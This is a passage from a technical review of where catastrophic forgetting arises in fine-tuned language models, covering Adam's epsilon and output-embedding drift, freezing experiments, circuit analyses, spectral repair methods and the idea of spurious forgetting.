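Δθ = −η m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

The constant ε, usually 10⁻⁸, prevents division by zero. If a parameter's gradient has the same value g at every step, then m̂ equals g and √v̂ equals |g|, so the size of the step is

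η |g| / (|g| + ε)

For a gradient of 10⁻⁷ and the usual ε, Adam's step is 10⁻⁷ / (1.1 × 10⁻⁷), or 0.91, times the learning rate. A gradient a thousand times larger would produce a step only a tenth longer, so size hardly matters as long as the gradient keeps its sign. Gradients that alternate in sign cancel in m̂ but not in v̂, so a token pulled in both directions moves less. An absent token is constantly pushed in one direction, so its steps should be close to full size. In the toy model, Adam's first step would move C's embedding as far as B's.

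Raising ε to 10⁻⁴ changes this. The same gradient of 10⁻⁷ now produces a step of only 0.001 of the learning rate.

Han and colleagues measured how far the parameters of three models moved over 120 training steps. With the usual ε, parameters with very small gradients moved about as far as those with large ones. Their net displacement was 67% to 90% of the total distance they travelled, so they moved mostly in one direction. These measurements pool the whole model, so they cannot show how much of the movement took place in the output table.

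Studies of training from scratch support the account of Adam. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) derives the same gradient and finds, in several models, that a token's v̂ rises roughly in proportion to how often the token occurs. Since Adam divides by the square root of v̂, it scales up a token's gradients about a hundred times more than those of a token ten thousand times as common.

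Kar (2026), in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, extends the argument to tokens that do occur, but rarely. When such a token appears, its large gradient also inflates v̂, which shortens the upward step. During the long gap that follows, v̂ fades and the small downward steps regain their size. Kar studies a simplified model with one adjustable score per token, evenly spaced occurrences and RMSProp, which is Adam without the averaging of gradients. When the gaps are long, the token's predicted probability settles at approximately this fraction of its real frequency:

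ρ(κ) = κ / (2(e^(κ/2) − 1))

Here κ is the number of steps between occurrences divided by the number of steps over which v̂ fades. At κ = 1 the token ends with 77% of the probability it should have, and at κ = 10 with 3%. A lower learning rate only delays this outcome. In the same model, the token's probability converges to the correct frequency under plain gradient descent.

One of Kar's proofs helps interpret changes in the output table, although Kar did not study forgetting. If training adds the same vector to every output embedding, all scores shift equally and the softmax gives the same probabilities, at least in a model with separate input and output tables. Only an embedding's movement relative to the others can change a prediction, so the total distance it has moved does not measure damage.

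### Freezing one group at a time

To test whether the movement causes forgetting, Han and colleagues trained six models of up to 1.4 billion parameters on 40 million tokens of Korean text and measured the loss on English and code. They divided the input embeddings, the output embeddings and the body into bands according to √v̂, then repeated the training with one band of one component frozen.

The lowest band, with √v̂ below 10⁻⁶, contains roughly three quarters or more of each output table but only about one per cent of the body. For a fairer comparison, they also froze the same number of parameters in the body and in the input table, choosing those with the lowest √v̂. The table gives the share of forgetting that each freeze removed in the five models that trained stably.

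| Model | Parameters frozen | Output embeddings | Input embeddings | Body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 38.7 million | 31.4% | 2.6% | 11.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 80.6 million | 33.7% | −0.5% | 0.4% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 48.2 million | 37.0% | 0.4% | 2.9% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 176.6 million | 31.3% | −1.0% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 110.0 million | 51.0% | tied | 12.3% |

Freezing the output band did not reduce learning of Korean in any of the five. This is strong evidence that part of the forgetting depends on changes to the output table.

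The evidence supports less than the paper's subtitle claims, *Catastrophic Forgetting Lives in the Output Embeddings of Tokens the Data Never Speak*. Targeted forgetting, as defined at the start, requires that most of the forgetting disappear when one small group of parameters stays fixed. Freezing removed more than half of it only in Qwen, and only by a small margin. Qwen's input and output embeddings are tied, so the freeze also protected the input embeddings. When Han and colleagues froze TinyLlama's entire output table, forgetting fell from 0.355 to 0.188 nats, so 53% of it remained even though the output embeddings had not changed.

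The body control is weaker than it looks, because it froze the parameters with the smallest gradients. Freezing the body band between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ removed 26% to 57% of the forgetting, more than freezing the output band did in three of the five models. In four models it also removed 13% to 41% of the learning, which is why Han and colleagues assign those parameters to learning. The exception is OLMo, where freezing the band removed 25.5% of the forgetting and only 1.0% of the learning. The band in that model holds about 93 million parameters, roughly half as many as the frozen output band. In these experiments, the output embeddings stand out mainly because freezing them sacrifices little learning. The body contributes at least as much forgetting in several models, but the parameters involved usually contribute to new learning too.

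### Predicting the damage by counting tokens

If the damage comes from tokens that are absent from the new training data, a dataset that lacks more of the old vocabulary should cause more forgetting. Han and colleagues define vocabulary deficiency as the share of positions in the old test text where the correct token occurs fewer than 1,000 times in the new data. This share can be calculated without any training. With Pythia's tokenizer, it is 63.2% for Korean, 55.9% for code and 33.9% for mathematics.

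In all three models tested, forgetting was greatest after training on Korean, followed by code and then mathematics. In Pythia-410M, the loss on old text rose by 0.657 nats after Korean, 0.080 after code and 0.043 after mathematics. The eightfold gap between Korean and code is partly due to the learning rate, which was tuned separately for each dataset and was more than three times higher for Korean than for code. When the same model was trained on code at the rate used for Korean, its loss on old text rose by 0.325 nats, which leaves a twofold gap.

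Three datasets per model is also a small sample, and Korean differs from English in more than its tokens. The measure did not reliably predict which model would forget more. Across ten combinations of model and data, its rank correlation with forgetting was 0.60, below the 0.7 threshold for success that Han and colleagues had preregistered. It can help someone choose between datasets for one model, but it doesn't predict how much the model will forget.

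### Changing one optimiser setting

The proposed remedy raises ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴ for the output table alone. This reduces a typical output parameter's step to less than a thousandth of its size. The same setting would reduce a typical body parameter's step to between a twentieth and a third of its size, because gradients there are much larger. Embeddings of tokens that are frequent in the new data also have larger gradients, so training can still change them.

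On Korean text, this removed between 39.4% and 67.9% of forgetting in seven models, from Pythia-410M to Pythia-12B. Learning of Korean also improved slightly in all seven. These figures come from the main runs, which averaged two or three random seeds. The Pythia-410M result was unreliable. With six seeds, the average reduction in forgetting dropped from 43.8% to 32.7%, and learning of Korean fell by 7.0%.

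Two other methods gave similar results, which suggests that the explanation is not specific to ε. One froze the output embeddings of all tokens that occurred fewer than 1,000 times in the new data, and the other updated an embedding only when its token appeared in the current batch. In each of the freezing experiment's five stable models, the three methods reduced forgetting by amounts within six percentage points of each other. General restraints did worse on Qwen. A penalty on moving any weight from its old value removed 64.3% of forgetting but also 15.4% of the learning, while freezing the six lowest layers slightly increased forgetting.

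One benchmark test suggests that these reductions in loss matter in practice. Han and colleagues trained Pythia-6.9B on mathematics, with 1% of the training data drawn from old text. Average accuracy on five general benchmarks fell from 65.9% to 62.7% with ordinary Adam, but only to 65.4% with an ε of 10⁻⁵ on the output table. Changing ε therefore prevented most of the drop, although this is one model in a milder setting than the Korean experiments.

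LoRA normally leaves the output table frozen. When Han and colleagues trained it too in Qwen, forgetting jumped from 0.12 to 2.82 nats, and raising ε for the table removed 91% of that. These runs used a learning rate ten times higher than ordinary fine-tuning. They also trained all of TinyLlama except its output table at the same high rate, without LoRA, and it lost 5.13 nats. With a high enough learning rate, training the rest of the network can ruin the model even when the output table stays frozen.

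### Instruction data and small models

The result depends heavily on the training data. Han and colleagues repeated the freezing test with two instruction datasets, the English Alpaca and its Korean counterpart, KoAlpaca. The figures are percentages of forgetting removed.

| Change to training | Pythia-410M, English | Pythia-410M, Korean | Pythia-1.4B, English | Pythia-1.4B, Korean | Qwen, English | Qwen, Korean |
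|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward networks frozen | 27.9 | 8.2 | 39.7 | 47.8 | 44.8 | 26.1 |
| Attention frozen | 16.0 | 42.7 | 7.0 | 30.2 | 17.2 | 15.5 |
| Output embeddings frozen | 2.7 | −3.7 | 0.3 | −1.6 | 11.6 | 46.9 |
| Larger ε for the output table | 14.6 | 29.8 | 5.6 | 33.1 | 6.0 | 43.3 |

When models were fine-tuned on English instructions, freezing the feed-forward networks reduced forgetting by 28% to 45%, but it also reduced learning by 4% to 15%. Freezing the output embeddings reduced forgetting by almost nothing in the two Pythia models and by 12% in Qwen, whose input and output embeddings are tied. Most fine-tuning of English models on English instructions is probably closer to this case than to training on a new language.

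The Korean columns are harder to interpret. In both Pythia models, a larger ε on the output table removed about 30% of forgetting, yet freezing the table completely removed none. Han and colleagues suggest that a complete freeze also blocks changes to the embeddings of frequent tokens that protect the old abilities. That may be right, but in TinyLlama, trained on ordinary Korean text, the complete freeze and the larger ε reduced forgetting by nearly the same amount. Freezing only the embeddings of rare tokens would test the explanation directly, but Han and colleagues report that test only for the ordinary Korean text, not for the instruction data.

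Freezing attention in the Pythia models removed 43% and 30% of forgetting on Korean instructions, with almost no loss of learning. So protecting the output table is not the only way to reduce forgetting with little loss of learning. Han and colleagues point out that freezing attention holds many parameters fixed and may indirectly change what happens in the output table. They leave open whether attention itself contributes to forgetting.

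Protecting the output table works only while the body of the network is still in reasonable condition. At the learning rate where Pythia-160M learned Korean best, its loss on old text rose by 3.1 nats, so the probability of the correct token fell by a factor of about 22 on average. Raising ε on the output table made the rise 22% larger. At a thirtieth of that learning rate, the model forgot far less, and freezing the lowest output band removed 69% of the forgetting.

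### Why later repair fails

If the drift of absent tokens causes forgetting, reversing it after training should restore the old ability. Han and colleagues compared the output table before and after training on Korean. In three models, a single direction accounted for 66% to 81% of the squared movement of absent tokens, compared with 3% to 13% for tokens common in the new data. A constant push shared by the absent tokens should produce this pattern.

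But subtracting the shared movement hardly helped. Removing different fractions of it recovered at most 0.7%, 2.5% and 4.6% of the forgetting in the three models. Removing all of it left forgetting about the same and reduced how much Korean the models had learned, leaving OLMo worse at Korean than its base model. Keeping only the shared movement made forgetting 1.6 to 2.4 times as large.

Han and colleagues infer from this that, as the embeddings drift together during training, smaller individual adjustments compensate for the drift and partly protect the old predictions. Removing the drift then leaves these adjustments correcting for something that is no longer there. The body may have adapted to the shifted embeddings in the same way, which would also explain why old embeddings no longer fit the trained network. To test this, they checked whether the average representation of old text had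 moved along the drift direction. The cosine was 0.25, well above chance but below the threshold of 0.3 they had set in advance, so they draw no conclusion about the body.

The shared drift may have been mostly harmless, which would weaken this case. Kar proved that a shift shared by the whole vocabulary changes no prediction, and more than half of Qwen's tokens were absent from the Korean data and drifted together. Freezing the embeddings of rare tokens did prevent forgetting, which counts against the simplest version of this idea. Still, nobody has shown directly that the shared drift, rather than some other change in the same embeddings, lowers the probability of the right English token.

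Repair works better when it is applied evenly across the whole network. Han and colleagues moved every parameter of a Qwen model, trained on Korean with 1% old text, part of the way back to its old value. Moving the parameters 5% of the way back reversed 11% of the forgetting and 1% of the learning, while moving them halfway reversed 81% of the forgetting and 30% of the learning. This fits the idea that the changed parts depend on each other, though any model will recover its old abilities if all its parameters return far enough.

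### Forgetting along a few output directions

Han and colleagues connect their single drift direction with a theory from Hidekel and Raviv (2026), in *Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank*, a workshop paper on image classifiers. Ramasesh and colleagues had a formula for how one training step on a new task changes the answers to an old one. Hidekel and Raviv give the total change after training on the new task has finished:

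Δf_A = −K_AB (K_BB + λI)⁻¹ r_B

The vector r_B holds the network's initial errors on the new task. K_BB describes how strongly the new examples influence each other's outputs, and K_AB how strongly they influence the outputs for old inputs. λ sets the strength of a penalty on changing the weights, and I is the identity matrix. All of these are known before training starts, so the formula can predict what the network will forget.

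In a small network that learned to recognise handwritten digits in stages, the predicted and actual changes pointed in almost the same direction (cosine above 0.99). One direction in the space of outputs contained 78% of the squared change, and six contained 97%. When the researchers replaced the real errors in the formula with random ones of equal size, they needed 52 directions to account for half of the change. The narrow damage therefore came from the relation between the two tasks, not from a general property of the network.

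They also compared networks that share one output layer across tasks with networks that have a separate output layer for each task. In the digit experiment, accuracy on earlier tasks dropped by 99.6 points with a shared output layer and by 9.4 points with separate ones. On small photographs, the drops were 85.8 and 16.7 points. Competition between old and new answers at the output evidently accounts for much of the loss in these networks. The comparison somewhat exaggerates this effect, because with separate output layers the tester tells the network which task an image belongs to, which rules out most of the wrong answers.

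None of this shows that the damage lies in the output layer of a language model. The formula is exact only when a single linear output layer is trained on top of frozen features, so forgetting can't arise anywhere else. When the whole network is trained, a change to an early layer can also shift the outputs along a single direction, so outputs that change in only a few directions don't imply that only a few parameters changed. Hidekel and Raviv list the instruction tuning of language models among the cases that break their assumptions, because they assume a squared-error loss and language models use a softmax loss.

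### A drift toward the new answer format

A model can also start to favour the wrong tokens without any change to its output table, if the late layers add something to the final representation that raises those tokens' scores. Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2025) found this in models that answer questions about images, in *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?*

Their main model, LLaVA-OneVision, feeds processed images into a language model with 28 layers. They trained it in turn on identifying bird species, counting objects, answering medical questions, reading text in pictures and telling the time from clocks. After each task, they tested it on eight general benchmarks not used in training. When they compared components, they kept the token embeddings, output table and normalisation frozen.

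They suspected the feed-forward networks in particular. In this model a feed-forward network computes

MLP(x) = W_down(φ(x W_gate) ⊙ (x W_up))

where φ is a fixed non-linear function and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The gate and up matrices detect features in the input, and the down matrix writes the result into the residual stream. If forgetting comes from what the network writes, then freezing only the down matrix should prevent much of it. The table shows the average change in percentage points over three orderings of the tasks.

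| Part trained | Gain on the task in training | Change on general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Whole language model | +31.8 | −23.3 |
| Feed-forward networks | +31.1 | −15.7 |
| Gate and up matrices only | +30.5 | −2.1 |
| Attention | +24.9 | −0.6 |

Freezing the down matrix reduced forgetting from 15.7 to 2.1 points and barely reduced learning. The attention result could partly reflect size, since attention has about 0.8 billion parameters and the feed-forward networks have 5.7 billion. Size is a poor explanation for the result of freezing the down matrix, because the gate and up matrices still contain two thirds of the feed-forward parameters. Both recipes also reduced forgetting in two other models, though LLaVA-NeXT still lost about eight points on the general benchmarks with either recipe, compared with 36 when the whole language model was trained.

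Zhu and colleagues measured the drift in output tokens by asking the model to caption 100 pictures at various stages of its training on counting. At each position in the caption, they recorded the highest probability the model gave to any of 38 number tokens, such as "7" or "three". Across training stages and methods, models with a stronger tendency toward numbers did worse on the general benchmarks, with a rank correlation of −0.84. This correlation alone is weak evidence about the cause, because any damage that grows during training would also correlate with the number bias.

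The next stage of training gives stronger evidence. Training the full model on the counting task lowered its average score on the general benchmarks from about 76% to 63%. The researchers then trained it on medical questions, which have more varied answers and little to do with the benchmarks, and the score rose to 74%. In the runs that had forgotten most, the bias toward numbers also shrank. Captions recovered too. After counting, one version of the model described a picture of footwear with "There are 2 boots that are grey and orange", and after the medical questions it gave an ordinary description again. The model had recognised the boots and their colours throughout. Training on unrelated data could hardly have restored 11 of the 13 lost points if the counting task had erased the abilities behind them.

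Zhu and colleagues also traced the drift to particular layers by multiplying each layer's changed contribution by the fixed output table. The last four or five layers produced most of the shift in token scores, and the feed-forward networks there often contributed more than twice as much as attention. When they froze the last five layers and trained the first 23, the model learned about as well as before and forgot much less. When they trained only the last five, it forgot little but also learned little. The late layers seem to cause forgetting mainly when the rest of the network is training too, so the forgetting can't be divided into a fixed share for each group.

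In these experiments the drift is in the late part of the body, whereas Han and colleagues find part of it in the output table. Both could be right. A set of counting answers contains very few different words, so it should be extremely deficient by the token-counting measure, and the output embeddings of most English tokens would have drifted if the output table had been trainable. The table was frozen in the comparison of components, so the loss of 15.7 points from training the feed-forward networks must come entirely from the body. A model that starts to answer everything with numbers may therefore have an intact output table.

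## The case that damage runs through the network

In Zhu and colleagues' tests, training the last five layers caused heavy damage only when the rest of the network was trained with them. This would be expected if old and new tasks share parameters at every depth, so that training on one task disturbs attention, feed-forward networks and the links between them in every layer. The damage seen at the output would then be the sum of many small changes.

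For one small step of plain gradient descent, this sum has a simple form. The change in the loss on old data is approximately

ΔL_old ≈ −η Σ_ℓ g_ℓ(old) · g_ℓ(new)

where η is the learning rate, and g_ℓ(old) and g_ℓ(new) are the gradients of the old and new losses for the parameters of layer ℓ. A layer adds to forgetting when its two gradients point in opposing directions. If each of 32 layers adds 0.02 nats, the loss rises by 0.64 nats, yet freezing any one layer prevents only about 3% of the rise. The targeted hypothesis predicts instead that a few terms make up most of the sum. The formula holds only for small steps. Over a long run the layers also adapt to each other, so their contributions no longer simply add up.

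*Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) describes forgetting as the result of changes in how a network encodes individual features. Later computations may then fail to read a feature that is still present in altered form. Mixture-of-experts models are built to keep tasks apart by sending different inputs through different sub-networks, called experts, but *Multi-Head Attention as a Source of Catastrophic Forgetting in MoE Transformers* reports that they still forget. These models mix several kinds of information before choosing an expert, so very different learning signals can reach the same expert and overwrite what it had learned.

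### Freezing parts of a translation model

In *Investigating Catastrophic Forgetting During Continual Training for Neural Machine Translation*, Gu and Feng (2020) tested the idea before the current generation of language models. Their transformers had an encoder, which reads the source sentence, and a decoder, which writes the translation. They trained the models first mainly on news, then on a narrower domain: laws for Chinese to English, biomedical text for English to French, and spoken language for English to German. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation.

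They then repeated the second stage with one part of the network frozen, such as the first two encoder layers or all the feed-forward networks. Almost none of these freezes made much difference to either domain. The distributed view predicts this, because the many parts left free would still cause most of the damage. But the result would be the same if two groups of parameters could each cause the whole loss alone, so the experiment does not prove that damage occurs at all depths.

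Freezing the decoder's output layer was an exception that favours the localists. It limited forgetting better than any other freeze and did not lower the score in the new domain. Han and colleagues later found much the same with output embeddings. When Gu and Feng trained only the output layer, translation was poor in both domains, so changes in that layer are enough to do harm. Among the component types, training only the feed-forward networks helped the new domain most but also caused forgetting more easily.

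Gu and Feng attribute forgetting to individual parameters. They scored each one by how much the loss should change if its output h were set to zero, which is roughly |h · ∂L/∂h|. Parameters that mattered for news usually still mattered after the second stage, and the most important tenth moved furthest. They conclude that excessive change in these parameters causes forgetting. That conclusion is too strong, because they suggest freezing the important parameters but do not report trying it. The score also contains a gradient, and parameters with large gradients may move further in any training. They also ranked the parameters within each module and then averaged over modules, so the result cannot distinguish early layers from late ones.

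### Attention heads that drop out of a circuit

More recent work looks for damage in circuits, which are subsets of a network's parts that together carry out a particular task. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) studies circuits made of attention heads, the units within an attention layer that each separately gather information from other positions. It compares two ways of training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce given answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The paper measures forgetting with six tests of other abilities, including general knowledge and programming.

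The method gives each attention head a mask value that marks whether the circuit needs it. The study's measure of damage, "differential circuit vulnerability", is the shift in a head's mask value between the base model and the fine-tuned one. The model learned the science task faster with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) than with reinforcement learning (RL) but forgot more, and the SFT circuit shared fewer heads with the base model's circuit than the RL circuit did. After SFT, heads had dropped out of the circuit in all 36 layers, with more losses in the middle and late layers. After RL, more heads stayed than dropped out in most layers.

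This is direct evidence of change at all depths, at least in attention. It is less certain evidence of damage, because a head's place in a circuit depends on what the rest of the network does with its output. Suppose fine-tuning changes only a late layer, which then stops using the output of a head in layer 5. The head's weights and output would be unchanged, but it would no longer be part of the circuit, so the measure would record a loss in layer 5. All of the study's results could therefore be consistent with damage confined to a few output layers.

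The circuits are also for the science task, not for the abilities that declined. A model that has learned to answer science questions more efficiently may need fewer heads for them without having lost anything else. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* itself describes SFT as a "compressor" that concentrates the new behaviour in a smaller circuit. The most necessary heads did not shift the most (the correlation between a head's necessity and its mask shift was −0.13 after SFT and 0.02 after RL). The RL model was trained from the SFT model, so some of the heads it shares with the base model may have left the circuit during SFT and returned during RL. The analysis also leaves out the feed-forward networks, which accounted for much of the forgetting on English instructions in Han and colleagues' tests.

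The difference between SFT and RL does appear in *PEFT-Arena* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of fine-tuning methods. When the whole of Qwen2.5-7B was trained on mathematics, SFT raised its mathematics score by 15.3 points but lowered its average on general tests by 12.7, while RL raised the mathematics score by 12.3 points and the general average by 1.7. However, the learning rate was 5 × 10⁻⁵ for SFT and 10⁻⁶ for RL, so part of the difference may come from SFT's much larger steps rather than from anything RL does to protect circuits.

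### A preprint that places the damage lower down

*Mechanistic Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning* (Lundstrom-Imanov, 2026) reports disrupted attention heads mainly in the lower layers, whereas the circuit study found more of them in the middle and late layers. It also reports large changes to representations in the middle of the network. If sound, these findings would be strong evidence against the view that forgetting happens mostly in the last layers. But the preprint has one author, and its versions differ in almost everything except the general conclusion.

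| | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 6, of which 3 closed | 20, of which 10 closed |
| Training | 12 sequences drawn from 24 tasks | One sequence: coding, mathematics, medical questions |
| Attention | 15% to 23% of heads severely disrupted, especially in lower layers | Attention becomes more diffuse in early layers |
| Middle of the network | Representations drift in layers 12 to 24 | CKA of 0.41 to 0.61 in the open models |
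| Access to closed models | Gradient and representation statistics recorded through company interfaces | Internal tracing described as impossible |

The last row is the most serious problem. The closed models in the earlier version are GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Companies that offer fine-tuning of such models normally return a tuned model, not its gradients or activations, as the later version acknowledges. Other details conflict too. The earlier version gives 400 billion parameters as the upper limit of its experiments but includes DeepSeek-V3.1, which it lists at 671 billion. It says every task had at least 50,000 training examples, but one task is HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. The later version describes its learning rate as both constant and decaying.

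The earlier version also reports a freezing test, with figures of 64% for attention, 23% for feed-forward networks and 8% for the output layer. No other work discussed here consistently gives attention such a large share, and Han and colleagues found that the shares varied greatly with the training data. The middle-layer CKA values are also far below the 0.98-plus that Zhao and colleagues measured through most of a 32-billion-parameter model. Three successive tasks could well change a model more than one round of instruction tuning. Still, given the contradictions, Lundstrom-Imanov's figures deserve very little weight until someone else reproduces them on one of the open models.

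### Distorted relations among examples

Huang and colleagues offer better evidence that forgetting goes along with changes inside the network. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on mathematics or medicine, then tested general ability through instruction following, factual questions and reasoning. Most of their methods, like LoRA, train only a small number of added parameters. One of these, orthogonal fine-tuning (OFT), multiplies weight matrices by rotations instead of adding a correction to them. With one version of OFT, the Qwen model gained 11.6 points on mathematics and lost 2.6 in general ability. With LoRA and a similar number of trainable parameters, it gained 7.2 and lost 7.8.

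Huang and colleagues ran the general test questions through each model before and after fine-tuning, then compared the two sets of activations using CKA and Procrustes distance divided by the size of the original activations. They also measured how much the cosine similarity between each pair of examples changed, which they call Gram distortion. Like the other two measures, it ignores a rotation shared by all examples. Across 20 fine-tuned models and eight places in the network, forgetting had a correlation of 0.71 with Procrustes distance, 0.49 with Gram distortion and −0.76 with CKA. The averages below come from one of the eight places.

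| Method | Procrustes distance | CKA | Forgetting (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OFT | 0.128 | 0.934 | 7.8 |
| LoRA | 0.181 | 0.856 | 16.0 |
| MiLoRA | 0.164 | 0.865 | 16.4 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.164 | 0.865 | 17.3 |
| PiSSA | 0.438 | 0.440 | 34.6 |

MiLoRA and PiSSA are variants of LoRA that start from the smallest and largest components of each weight matrix, respectively. The relationship between distortion and forgetting in the table depends largely on the two extremes, OFT and PiSSA. Among the three methods in between, LoRA distorts the representations most but forgets least. PiSSA is also an unusual case to generalize from, because it ruined some models altogether. After PiSSA training on mathematics, Llama's score in the subject fell from about 28% to under 1%.

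The main difficulty in judging the role of depth is that the correlation pools all eight places. Each fine-tuned model has a single forgetting score, which is counted eight times, once for each place. The result therefore can't show whether distortion in the early layers predicts forgetting as well as distortion in the late ones. Even separate correlations wouldn't establish the cause, because a change in an early layer carries through the residual stream to later layers. Huang and colleagues describe these analyses as diagnostics, not a complete causal theory.

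Some of the measured forgetting may not be lost ability. After full fine-tuning on mathematics, the Llama model scored 12.7% on WinoGrande, a test of everyday reasoning with two options per question. Guessing would score about 50%, so the model probably failed to give its answers in the expected form. On HellaSwag, which also tests everyday reasoning, the same model scored 63.8%, close to the 64.4% of the model trained with RL.

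An experiment with OFT comes closer to separating the effects of early and late layers. OFT's rotations were often much stronger in the later layers than in the early ones. Huang and colleagues took the average strength in the first five layers of the Qwen model as a reference and scaled the rotations in the other layers toward it, without further training. Training on mathematics had lowered the general score by 2.6 points, and rescaling reduced that loss to 0.3. For the model trained on medicine, rescaling turned a loss of 4.6 points into a gain of 0.6. It also slightly improved the models' scores on mathematics and medicine.

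This result supports the localist view. The first five layers stayed close to their fine-tuned state and almost all of the general ability returned, so the changes there evidently did little damage on their own. But the rescaled region included every layer above the fifth, which is most of the network rather than a few output layers. Rewinding all layers to 0.4 of full strength also worked, with general scores slightly above the base model's in both domains. Both methods restored general ability, which suggests that the total amount of change matters as well as its location. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences between the two methods mean little.

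### Small components of the weight change

Abro and Tahir (2026), in *Spectral Unforgetting*, divide the damage by the size of the components that make up each weight change. For any weight matrix, let Δ be the fine-tuned version minus the original. Singular value decomposition writes Δ as a sum of simple parts:

Δ = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part responds to one direction in the input, v_i, and writes one direction to the output, u_i. The singular value s_i gives the part's strength. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 4,096 singular values. After fine-tuning, a few are usually large and the rest are small and closely spaced.

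Abro and Tahir treat the few large parts as what the model learned and the many small ones as noise. Each training step uses a small batch of examples, and accidental features of that batch shift the weights. Nothing in the new task corrects these shifts, so they accumulate and may disturb old abilities. This can happen in any matrix being trained, so if this explanation is right, damage should appear at every depth.

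Random-matrix theory predicts that the largest singular value of an n by n matrix of independent noise with standard deviation σ is about 2σ√n, so noise alone should not produce larger ones. The repair method, DG-Hard, estimates σ from the median singular value and sets its cutoff slightly above this limit, at 2.86 times the median for a square matrix. If the median is 0.010, it deletes every part with a singular value below about 0.029. It then adds the remaining parts to the original weights. The method needs no data or further training.

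Abro and Tahir fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on seven tasks each, including medical questions and logical reading problems. They then tested all 14 models on nine benchmarks from other areas. Scores collapsed on at least one benchmark for 13 of the 14 models, but the collapses were narrow. Of the 126 scores, 30 fell by three points or more, 55 rose by at least that much, and 41 changed by less than three points.

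The table compares DG-Hard with three alternatives. WiSE-FT moves every weight the same fraction of the way back to its value before fine-tuning, FAPM removes selected changes to individual weights, and LoRA replaces ordinary fine-tuning. "Damage healed" is the average share of each lost score that returned.

| Method | Damage healed | Gains on other benchmarks kept | Score on the trained task, relative to ordinary fine-tuning |
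|---|---|---|---|
| DG-Hard | 80.9% | 73.1% | 97.3% |
| WiSE-FT | 76.3% | 55.8% | 97.5% |
| FAPM | 86.9% | −6.2% | 77.8% |
| LoRA | 85.8% | 4.7% | 94.9% |

DG-Hard repaired most of the damage, but this doesn't establish that the small parts caused it. WiSE-FT shrinks large and small parts by the same proportion and repaired almost as much, and both figures have margins of error of four to five points. The methods differ more clearly in how much of the gains they preserved, which suggests that the large parts account for most of them. The comparison did not include a direct test, which would add only the small parts to the original model and check whether the old abilities decline.

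However, there is evidence that some of the large parts do the damage in LoRA. Abro and Tahir cite Shuttleworth and colleagues, who found that LoRA introduces strong new directions, nearly at right angles to those in the original weights, and that reducing their singular values reduces forgetting. LoRA's corrections have low rank, so they cannot contain a dense mass of small parts, and the two results could describe different kinds of training.

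Han and colleagues' experiment on the output table is harder to reconcile with DG-Hard. Keeping only the shared drift of absent tokens made forgetting worse, so the smaller changes seemed to protect old predictions. The procedures differ, because the experiment kept a single direction while DG-Hard keeps every part above its threshold. But small changes can't be assumed to be harmless noise or harmful residue in every matrix.

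The size of a singular value also doesn't indicate how deep in the network a change is, since the change in the last layer has both small and large parts. DG-Hard repairs each matrix separately, but its healing rates combine all the repaired matrices, so a localist could argue that most of the benefit comes from repairing the last few layers. Repairing only those layers in one test and only the layers below them in another would show how much of the 80.9% comes from each group.

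## The case that the ability survives but is not used

Some drops in test scores are too deep for lost ability alone to explain. After training on mathematics, for example, one Llama model scored far below chance on WinoGrande. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) report a similar case in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. After they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on mathematics for one pass through the data, its score on BoolQ, a test of yes/no questions, fell from 84.3% to 8.8%. This is also far below chance, so the model had probably stopped answering in the form the test accepts.

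If a model still has an ability but no longer applies it, the forgetting is behavioural. Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting. They describe performance on a task as the sum of "task alignment" and "underlying knowledge", where alignment is how well the model applies what it knows to the task. The sum is only a loose description, since knowledge that the model never applies doesn't improve its performance. They argue that performance often drops because the model loses alignment, while most of its knowledge remains.

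### A switch at any depth

The targeted and catastrophic hypotheses are both about where the damage is. This view leaves the location open. Suppose that somewhere in the network an old computation a(x) and a new one b(x) compete for influence on the output:

f(x) = s · a(x) + (1 − s) · b(x), with s = σ(c)

If c is 3, the old computation gets 95% of the weight. Fine-tuning that moves c to −3 cuts this to 5%, and the model appears to have forgotten the old task even though a(x) has not changed. Real transformers have no single number like c, but attention and feed-forward networks can produce a similar effect with many parameters.

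Such a switch could act early or late in the network. An early switch might determine what kind of request the prompt contains, so that the middle layers never retrieve the old answer. With a late switch, the middle layers retrieve the answer but the last layers output something else, as seems to have happened with the picture captions that turned into counts. If the switch were early, the answer would be missing from the upper layers' activations, so a probe there would fail and similarity scores would fall, even though the weights that store the answer had not changed. Representational forgetting, as defined earlier, therefore doesn't prove that the knowledge has left the weights.

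Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan proposed an early version of this idea in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*, released in 2023. They suggested that a language model implicitly infers its task from the prompt, and that fine-tuning biases this inference toward the new tasks. If so, a prompt unlike the fine-tuning data should escape the bias, and they recovered suppressed abilities by changing the prompt. The central idea is thus older than the paper by Zheng and colleagues, who describe themselves as the first to identify spurious forgetting in language models that learn tasks in sequence.

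### Facts about invented people

Nobody knows exactly which facts an ordinary model held before fine-tuning or where it learned them. Zheng and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing 200,000 people, each with a birthday, a birth city, a university, a major, an employer and the employer's city. They then trained a language model from random starting weights on biographies of 100,000 of these people, with five differently worded versions of each biography.

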